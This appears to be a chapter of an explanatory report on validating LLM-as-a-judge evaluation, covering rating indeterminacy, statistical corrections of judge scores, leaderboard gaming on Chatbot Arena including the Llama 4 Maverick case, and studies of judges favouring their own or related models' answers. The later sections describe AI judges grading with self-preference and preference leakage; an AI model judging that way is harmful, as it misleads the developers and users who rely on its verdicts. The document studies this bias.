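These tests treat disagreement among people as noise around a shared opinion, but sometimes the question itself allows several answers. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object to the usual practice of merging several human ratings into one "gold" label, because for many items the criteria have more than one valid interpretation. They call this rating indeterminacy. For example, a careful rater could accept either "rude" or "direct" as a label for the reply "As I explained above, the deadline is Friday".

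Merged labels can favour the wrong judge. In an invented example, 60 of 100 replies are clear cases and 40 are ambiguous. For the ambiguous ones, raters would accept either label but lean slightly towards one when they have to choose.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 54 | 59 |
| Matches the merged label on the 40 ambiguous replies | 32 | 20 |
| Agreement with merged labels | 86% | 79% |
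| Verdicts that raters would reject | 6 | 1 |

Judge A has higher agreement with the human raters, but it makes six real mistakes and Judge B makes only one. Rating more items would only make the wrong conclusion, that Judge A is better, look more certain. An evaluator can avoid this error by asking raters to mark every label they would accept, which takes some extra time per item.

Raters can also disagree because they belong to groups with different views. A judge can pass Omar and colleagues' test while disagreeing with a minority of raters, because the program picks the rating to replace from all raters. When the minority's view matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires collecting enough ratings from each.

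### Correcting a judge's score

An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate score doesn't need a judge that could pass for a person. Human ratings on a small random sample show how far the judge's average is off, and the evaluator can subtract the error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

corrected score = judge's mean on many answers + mean of (human score − judge's score) on a few other answers

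Suppose a judge approves 70% of a model's 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, rated by both people and the judge, the human approval rate is 6 percentage points lower than the judge's. Subtracting this difference from 70% gives a corrected score of 64%.

The uncertainty has two sources:

variance = (variance of judge's scores) / 10,000 + (variance of differences) / 200

A yes-or-no score with mean p has variance p(1 − p), so the judge's scores have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of answers, the differences between their scores have a variance of 0.15 − 0.06², or about 0.146. The corrected score then has a variance of 0.21 / 10,000 + 0.146 / 200, or about 0.00075, compared with 0.64 × 0.36 / 200, or about 0.00115, for the 200 human ratings alone. This reduces the margin of error from 6.6 points to 5.4. An evaluator without a judge would need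 about 306 human ratings to get the same precision, or 315 if the judge had rated an unlimited number of answers instead of 10,000.

The uncorrected score of 0.70 has a margin of only 0.9 points, and it is wrong by 6.

A refinement gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is 0.69, and the estimate using 200 human ratings is then about as precise as one from 356 human ratings without a judge. Without this weighting, a poor judge can make the estimate worse than one from the human ratings alone.

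The savings are modest but can be worthwhile. At the prices in Han and Kim's study, 10,000 judge verdicts cost about $26. MT-Bench's raters earned about $1 per comparison, so needing 156 fewer ratings would save about $156, and far more if the raters were physicians.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for such corrections, recommends choosing the answers for human rating at random and adjusting the judge's prompt on separate data. Otherwise the judge may fit the 200 rated answers better than the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. The software does not report a corrected result when there are fewer than 15 human ratings. It also treats a judge as not worth using when the squared correlation between its scores and people's is below 0.2, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43.

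Random selection is hard when the available raters differ from the people whose opinions matter. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan and colleagues, 2026) combines human ratings with ratings from language models that play different kinds of people, and adjusts for the unrepresentative sample by giving some ratings more weight. The method also fits a model to the unrepresentative sample, and the result can be trusted if either the weights or this model is good enough.

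The two purposes also require dividing the ratings differently. An evaluator who can afford 300 ratings should have three people rate each of 100 answers to run Omar and colleagues' test. For a corrected score, one rating on each of 300 answers is usually better, because differences between answers add more uncertainty than differences between raters.

### Why a judge can at best halve the ratings needed

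Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much any such correction can save. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones,

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − r²)

A gain of 2 means that 100 human ratings with the judge are as informative as 200 without it. Dorner and colleagues proved that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of human ratings needed, however many verdicts it gives.

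Suppose, for example, that a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. A program that called every answer correct would be just as accurate. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones, and the gain is 1.8. If it instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 correct ones, its accuracy is the same but the gain is only 1.25.

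A judge can have high agreement and no bias and still not reduce the number of human ratings needed. If it approves a random 90% of this model's answers, its average is exactly right and it agrees with the truth 82% of the time, but its correlation with the truth, r, is 0. The evaluator still needs as many human ratings as before to know that the average is right.

The theorem assumes that:

- each answer is either right or wrong, and so is each verdict;
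- the evaluator picks the answers for human rating at random;
- the corrected score is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for every model;
- the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model.

For the standard correction method, Dorner and colleagues extended the result to judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the tested model, the limit rises in proportion, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could in principle save up to three quarters of the ratings.

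In practice, the gain was mostly below the limit of 2. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The gain stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B helped, though the gain was still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier applications of the method, where the gain rarely exceeded 1.5.

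The last assumption fits questions with a correct answer better than it fits pairwise comparisons. In pairwise comparisons, the model's win rate takes the place of its accuracy, and a good new model may win only 60% of the time. A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time then falls outside the theorem. The formula for the gain still applies, and the table shows its results when people prefer each side half the time, the judge errs equally in both directions and ties are left out.

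| Judge's agreement with people | r² | Gain | 200 ratings do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.6% | 0.12 | 1.14 | 228 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 267 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 | 392 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5.26 | 1,053 |

The first row is GPT-4.1's agreement with Search Arena users in 2025, which is so low that the model would hardly be worth using for this purpose. The third row is the 85% agreement from MT-Bench, which came mostly from pairs of models that were easy to tell apart. Even a judge that good would barely double the value of the human ratings.

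A judge can do better when checking an answer is much easier than writing it. A reference solution or a physician's list of criteria may have this effect, because it gives the judge information that the tested model lacked. Dorner and colleagues also mention judges trained for a specific task with plenty of data, and tests of cheap models that are weaker than the judge. Sorting the questions into groups and correcting each group separately might help a little, but in their experiments with leading models it rarely gained more than a factor of two over sorted human ratings alone.

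Comparing models takes more ratings than scoring one. In the earlier example, with 200 human ratings for each of two models, the difference between their corrected scores has a margin of error of nearly 8 points if the errors are independent. Halving the margin takes about four times as many ratings. If the judge had the same bias towards every model, the ranking would need no correction, and an evaluator could skip many of these ratings. But GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models in Han and Kim's study, and a correction estimated only on other developers' models would not have removed that bias.

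## Training on data from the site that supplies the prompts

Human ratings can show how far off a judge's scores are, but not whether a tested model was trained for the benchmark. On a ground-truth benchmark, the main worry is that a model has memorised the answers. A judged benchmark has no answer key to memorise, but developers can still raise a model's score by training it on other material.

### What can leak without an answer key

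| What leaks | How it can raise the score | Can a search for matching text find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | The developer trains on good answers to them | Usually |
| Near copies of the prompts | The same, with rewordings or translations | Seldom |
| The baseline's answers | The model learns to imitate or outdo them | Only if the wording is the same |
| The rubric | The model learns to mention whatever earns points | Only if the wording is the same |
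| The taste of the voters or the judge | The model learns the length, layout and tone they reward | No |

An overlap search looks in the training data for runs of words from each benchmark prompt. If a prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty", the search would find an exact copy but miss "My daughter is ten and wants to know where the salt in seawater comes from", even though training on one question helps a model answer the other. A program can instead compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but someone has to choose how similar two texts must be to count as a match. The program will miss rewordings if that threshold is too strict and flag different questions about the sea if it is too loose.

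Searching training data for text that matches the benchmark's prompts can't detect whether a model has been fitted to the preferences of the raters or the judge. A developer can learn these preferences from published votes, from a judge's verdicts or by trying out several versions of a model. Training on data written by the judge or a related model can also give a model the judge's preferences.

There is little direct evidence that prompts leaked. Tsai and colleagues found 13 word-for-word copies of AlpacaEval instructions, but even if each had turned a loss into a win, a model's win rate would have risen by only 1.6 percentage points. MT-Bench's questions have been public since 2023, which makes exposure likely but doesn't prove it. Arena-Hard's prompts could have leaked before the benchmark existed, because visitors had already sent them to the models on Chatbot Arena, and a company that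 runs its own model receives the prompts sent to it.

An evaluator who knows which prompts leaked can easily measure the effect. Suppose 50 of 500 prompts leaked, and a model wins 80% of its comparisons on those and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate of 53% is unremarkable given a margin of error of about 4 points, but the 30-point gap between the two groups is far too large to be chance.

### Repeated prompts and unequal access

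In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined several aspects of Chatbot Arena, including whether its prompts are too varied to learn in advance, given that visitors can ask anything. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, so the team had access to the prompts those models had received and an interest in the outcome.

The study examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. On average, about 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, or 9% counting prompts with very similar embeddings. The rates for the whole site are probably higher, because Cohere could not see repeats sent only to other companies' models.

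Repeated prompts alone give a modest advantage. If a developer has seen 9% of next month's prompts and its model wins 20 percentage points more often on those, its overall win rate rises by 1.8 percentage points. For a model that had been winning half its comparisons, that adds about 13 rating points.

Knowing which kinds of requests are becoming common could help more. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A developer who notices this can add Russian training data without copying any prompts.

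Some developers see far more of this traffic than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) together received 29.7%. A company that runs its own model gets every prompt sent to that model, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data. Testing more versions also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one test version on the site to 19.4% with three.

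In Arena's *our response*, the site's operators objected that the paper undercounted open models, whose share they put at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues' estimate of about 9% counts only models with fully open licences. Adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6%. The operators also said they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often have several of the best models.

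The paper's striking figures on access are less reliable. Singh and colleagues report that single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, against about 3% for those from some small developers. These are the highest daily rates in samples of 100 to 200 comparisons. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 comparisons out of 100 on the day after the date in the model's name, when a new model needs many votes. The paper also has no direct evidence that any of these companies trained on the prompts they received, though Singh and colleagues think it likely.

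### The fine-tuning experiment

To estimate how useful the data is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three versions of the 7-billion-parameter base model behind part of Cohere's Command family. For each version, a different share of the training examples came from Chatbot Arena comparisons. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers following instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Each version trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples.

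The three versions then answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The team also tested the three versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

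The win rate rose by 26.4 points, far more than chance could explain with 500 prompts. Singh and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 112%, which is so large partly because the starting rate was low. They consider the estimate conservative because they didn't tune the training and large companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data.

The operators replied that the 112% figure is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, because Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and no human votes. That is correct, and the 98.6% correlation with the site's ranking, which the paper cites in support, was obtained with a judge other than GPT-4o. But in October 2026, Arena reported that its researchers had trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million of the site's votes, together with rewards based on rubrics, and that the model rose to second place on the live image leaderboard. Training on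 the site's votes can therefore improve a model's live ranking, at least for images. How much it helps a text model with real voters is not yet known.

### How much of the gain is overfitting

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that don't help elsewhere. Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains don't generalise beyond Arena. MMLU is a weak test of whether gains generalise, because a model acquires most of its factual knowledge before fine-tuning. Even a version that had become a much better assistant might score about the same. The scores also don't fall steadily as the share of Arena data grows, since the version with 70% scored higher than the one with 30%.

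Learning what users ask for is partly legitimate. If many people want help with faulty code, a model trained on such requests will serve them better, and a benchmark should reward it. About three quarters of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data, as one would expect if the model was mainly learning to answer ordinary chat requests. The version trained without Arena data may have had too few such requests in its training data.

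Other parts of the gain would be worth less to users, such as any that comes from test prompts repeated in the training data. Singh and colleagues call Arena-Hard a held-out set but don't report searching the training data for its prompts. Repeated prompts can't explain the whole gain, though. If 9% of the prompts had near copies in the training data and the model won all of those comparisons, its win rate would rise by only about 7 points.

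The judge's stylistic preferences could account for more of the gain. The paper doesn't mention style control, and a model trained on Arena data might learn to write longer answers with more headings. The paper also describes the Arena data only as samples from comparisons on the site. If those samples included answers from stronger models, the fine-tuned model may have learned from the content of those answers as well as from the prompts.

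Arena's requests also differ from what many other users ask for. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents, and its visitors are disproportionately software developers. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. A company that needs a model to summarise long contracts should therefore not expect the full 26-point gain from training on Arena data.

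A more informative experiment would have given all three versions similar requests from another site and had people compare the answers. A gain there would be progress for chatbot users, and the difference between that gain and the one on Arena-Hard would show how much was overfitting. Without this comparison, the experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly raise an Arena-Hard score, but not how much of the 26 points came from useful practice and how much from fitting the test.

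### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement credited an "experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417 (Willison, 2025). Within days, the site's operators complained that the version Meta had entered on the leaderboard was different from the one it had released. They said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

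The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customised version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The operators then tested the downloadable version, and AINews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

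Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page that combines results from many benchmarks, ranks the downloadable model 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release. But the leaderboard's rating was for a version that people could not get. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in that version's name.

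This can happen without a leaked prompt, so a search of the training data for overlap with the prompts could have found none. The published answers suggest that Meta had adapted the model to the voters' taste, though they don't show how, or how much of the rating came from style.

### Private tests of many variants

Meta had also tested many versions before the release. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons on the site from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, though some attributions may be wrong because they rely on the models' own answers. Developers saw the ratings of all their own test versions, but the site published ratings only for versions that were released.

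A developer who tests many variants and releases the highest-rated one benefits partly from luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of a rating from chance alone is about 6.3 points. If 50 variants are equally good, the highest rating among them will on average be about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 18 points for this case, and the operators' analysis gives about 11.

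The other gain comes from real differences between variants. In one of the paper's examples, the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Together with chance, the measured ratings then have a standard deviation of

√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21

and the best of 50 will on average score about 47 points above the mean. About 43 of those points reflect how much voters really prefer that variant, and 4 are luck. The 20 points are an assumption, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on it.

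The operators objected to this, saying that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread and that its claim of 100 points or more had nothing to do with the site. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since 10 variants add about 100 points in a summary, but 20 variants add about 50 in the main text.

The operators also argued that luck disappears as new votes come in, so any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. They are right about luck, since new votes in the example would remove the 4 points. But the 43 points would remain, and a competitor that had tested only one variant would have had no chance to gain those. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the variant Arena's voters like best is also the better model, and Maverick is a reason to doubt that.

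Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the site itself with two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operators pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points each, overlap. A gap of this size is expected from chance, but a developer who could publish only the higher rating would still benefit.

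The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret and whether it favoured large companies. Private testing was not secret, because LMSYS (2024) had described it in a public policy dated 1 March 2024. It is less clear whether testing several variants at once was public knowledge. The operators promised in their reply that a future policy would explicitly allow it, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* does. The operators also said that every developer had the same right and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only through talks with the operators in late 2024, and they found no private models from universities.

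Arena says that by May 2025 it had run more than 300 private tests of unreleased models and evaluated more than 400 public ones. The operators present the private tests as a form of openness, because companies try out many versions anyway and Arena lets the public influence which ones go forward. Their first reply to Willison stressed that the site publishes only the score of the released model. Willison objected that this was the problem, since a developer can pick the best of dozens of scores while the others stay unpublished.

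### The rules in 2026

The operators have since fixed several of these problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they strengthened their filter for repeated prompts. The filter limits how often the most repeated prompts count and removes about 10% of votes. It compares hashes, short codes computed from a text, which usually match only if the texts are identical, so reworded prompts probably still get through. Since September 2025, a model that its developer tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" label until it receives enough new votes after its release. The operators had originally promised this label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel.

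Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy as of October 2026, also addresses the Maverick case. A developer that wants a rating at launch for a model available only on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model is different, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it has tested the released version. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

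Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. These changes would limit selection most directly, but the site's operators have not adopted them. Under the current policy, developers can still test several variants, if the system has capacity, and receive the results privately. The new label addresses luck, but a developer can still choose the variant that voters like best.

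Arena also still gives developers of unreleased models conversation data, expressly to help them improve their models. Its 2024 policy limited this to samples of up to 20% of the votes, while the current policy gives no percentage. Arena now has a commercial reason to keep developers interested. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, earning money at an annual rate of $100 million. Some of the companies that Arena ranks are therefore now its customers, though this is not evidence that the rankings are biased.

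### Fresh, private and dated prompts

Benchmark makers can replace their prompts regularly, keep them secret or record when each one first appeared.

Fresh prompts work well against memorisation. Arena-Hard's software can select new ones from users' conversations, and a run costs about $20 per model, so testing 50 models on a new set every month would cost about $12,000 a year. Keeping scores comparable over time is harder, because some of the same models must answer both the old and new sets, and companies keep shutting down old models and judges. Fresh prompts also don't help much when a model has learned the general type of request. If Arena-Hard's prompts really were new to Singh and colleagues' model, its whole 26-point gain came on fresh prompts.

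A private set of prompts is hard to keep secret. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the prompts there to test it, and the developer could in principle store them. The rubric can stay hidden only if the judge runs on the evaluator's own computers or on those of a company that isn't being tested. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad prompts or mistaken verdicts, so they have to trust the evaluator. Evaluators can compromise by publishing each set after retiring it, which lets outsiders check it but requires a steady supply of replacements.

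When prompts are dated, an evaluator can test for contamination directly by comparing a model's win rate on prompts from before and after the end of its training data. A clear drop is a warning sign. With 500 prompts in each group, the difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the test would miss a small amount of contamination. The win rate may also drop because newer prompts are harder or more often in Russian. To allow for that, the evaluator can check whether an older model, which can't have trained on either group, shows the same drop. This second comparison raises the margin of error to almost 9 points, and getting it back to 6 takes about twice as many prompts.

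New prompts don't help against a model that has learned the graders' preferences, because the same voters or the same judge will grade the new answers. Style control removes part of the effect, but only for features that evaluators measure, such as length and headings. A flattering tone or a row of emoticons would still affect the score. Evaluators could make the judge's preferences harder to learn by changing the judge each round, but they would then have to regrade the old answers with each new judge.

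## Judges that favour models related to them

A developer can teach a model the judge's preferences without meaning to. Many developers train small models on a stronger model's answers, because such answers are cheap and usually good. If the stronger model later serves as the judge, the small model may score well partly because it writes the way the judge does. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this inflation of scores its name. They distinguish three ways in which the generator, the model that writes the training answers, can be related to the judge:

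- The generator and the judge are the same model.
- One descends from the other, because developers trained it further or trained a new model on its answers.
- Both belong to one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models, and share much of their design and training data.

Tsai and colleagues' AlpacaEval experiment, in which GPT-4o supplied model answers and later judged the result, is an example of the first kind.

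### Generator, student and judge

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The team then created "student" models by fine-tuning three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They used the base versions, which had only learned to continue text, because the chat versions might already have learned from some other model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, comparing two students with the same base at a time.

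One student may really be better than another, if its generator wrote better answers. Every competent judge should notice that, so the experiment looks at how far the verdict depends on who judges. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. Then

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

leakage score = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

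On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini got these results:

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge scored its own student higher than the other judge's student. GPT-4o's student averaged 45.95% across the two judges, and GPT-4o scored it 9.15 points higher, a gap equal to 19.9% of that average. Gemini's student averaged 54.05%, and Gemini also scored it 9.15 points higher, or 16.9% of its average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

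When the averages are near 50%, as here, the score nearly equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points (18.3). If both judges are equally biased, each gives its student about 9 extra points. But the score would be the same if one judge were neutral and the other gave its student about 18 extra points. To find out which judges were responsible, three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least, measured against the majority verdicts of these three people.

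| Generators that also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The table averages the two benchmarks. Two of the six pairs show practically no leakage. A score near zero does not rule out bias, because two judges with the same taste could both overrate the same student and still agree. The scores are also approximate. When the team reworded the judge's instructions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

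### Kinship, share of data and training method

Li and colleagues varied the relation between generator and judge using the Mistral students from the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation of judge to generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator descends from judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator descends from judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
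| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the tests of descent, a Mistral model trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new Mistral model. The original judge favoured the new model almost as strongly as it had favoured the first one. A developer could therefore train a model on downloaded data generated by an open model and give it GPT-4o's style without knowing that GPT-4o was involved.

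In the family tests, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students in the first case, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them in the second. The older judges' low score may come from random mistakes rather than different preferences. Weaker judges make more of these mistakes, which push all win rates towards 50% and shrink the gap between judges.

Developers usually mix data from several sources, so the team also replaced part of the generator's answers with human writing or other models' answers, varying the generator's share from 10% to 70%. The score rose with the generator's share, and the team found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

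The form of the training mattered more. Fine-tuning on the generator's answers gave the 23.6% in the table. Direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, gave 5.2%. Putting four of the generator's answers in the prompt, without training, gave −2.7%. The low figure for preference optimisation may have little to do with the method itself, because in that test the generators only picked the better of two answers, so the students never trained on text the generators had written.

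Small students tended to show more leakage than large ones. The average was 26.8% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion. Larger models are usually more prone to memorising leaked text, however. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mostly pick up features that recur in every answer, such as format.

### Leakage without a leaked prompt

All the student models trained on the same 30,000 prompts. If some of those prompts resembled benchmark prompts, every student had the same advantage, so the overlap is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed about the winner. Preference leakage can occur without any benchmark items in the training data, because the student answers any question in the generator's style.

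A small text classifier could detect that manner, correctly identifying which of three student models had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When the judges were asked which of two answers came from their own student, they were right in 30% to 52% of cases, no better than chance. They evidently favoured their students without being able to identify them.

When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the drop was smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change. Having a single model rewrite the answers also makes them more alike, which would lower the score whatever feature the rewriting was meant to remove. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

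A real leaderboard gives much weaker evidence than the experiment. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena did. But a typical model's rank differs by about two places between the two leaderboards.

### Self-recognition and familiar text

Before anyone studied student models, researchers suspected that judges favour their own answers. The MT-Bench study looked for this self-preference but had too little data to confirm it or rule it out. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had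 written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference grew roughly in line with it. When the summaries carried false authorship labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the one labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles, but not clearly on the other. The researchers noted that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could raise the measures of both recognition and self-preference.

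In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) offered a simpler explanation. They found that judges rated text more highly than people did when it had low perplexity, meaning that the judge assigned high probability to its words. This held whether or not the judge had written the text. A judge's own answers and those of its student models would then benefit because they have low perplexity for the judge. This explanation fits preference leakage better than recognition does.

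Later experiments suggest that familiarity explains much of self-preference, but not all of it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had picked each set. When the sets were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another model's, regardless of which model had actually picked them. Benchmarks normally hide the models' names, but an answer can still reveal which model wrote it, as Grok's sometimes did in GDPval.

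*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges only check outputs against criteria. It measured the bias as a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. Among the texts most familiar to the judge, the ratio was 1.03 on HealthBench and 1.48 on a programming benchmark. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all of the bias on HealthBench, but clearly not on the programming benchmark, where the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge attributed to itself.

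### Deserved preference and bias

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right rather than because it is biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated these two possibilities in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics, knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the team looked at the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

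On mathematics, when Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. Better models were generally better judges, but on mathematics and knowledge they also tended to choose their own answer more often in the rare cases where it was wrong.

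A judge that made an error while solving a problem may make it again while grading and accept the same sort of wrong answer from any model, so its support for its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra support the judge gives its own answer, compared with the replacement, counts as self-preference.

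| Judge and test | Support for its own worse answer | Extra compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 43.2% | +0.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

After this correction, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. That average includes judges that favoured the other model's mistake, and these partly offset judges such as Qwen2.5 72B, whose 20 extra points would matter on any leaderboard. Its mathematics figure is based on only 20 questions, though. The last row comes from one of Panickssery and colleagues' own tasks, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was worse. The result casts doubt on whether GPT-4 favoured its summaries because it had written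 them.

The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning after applying their correction, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models.

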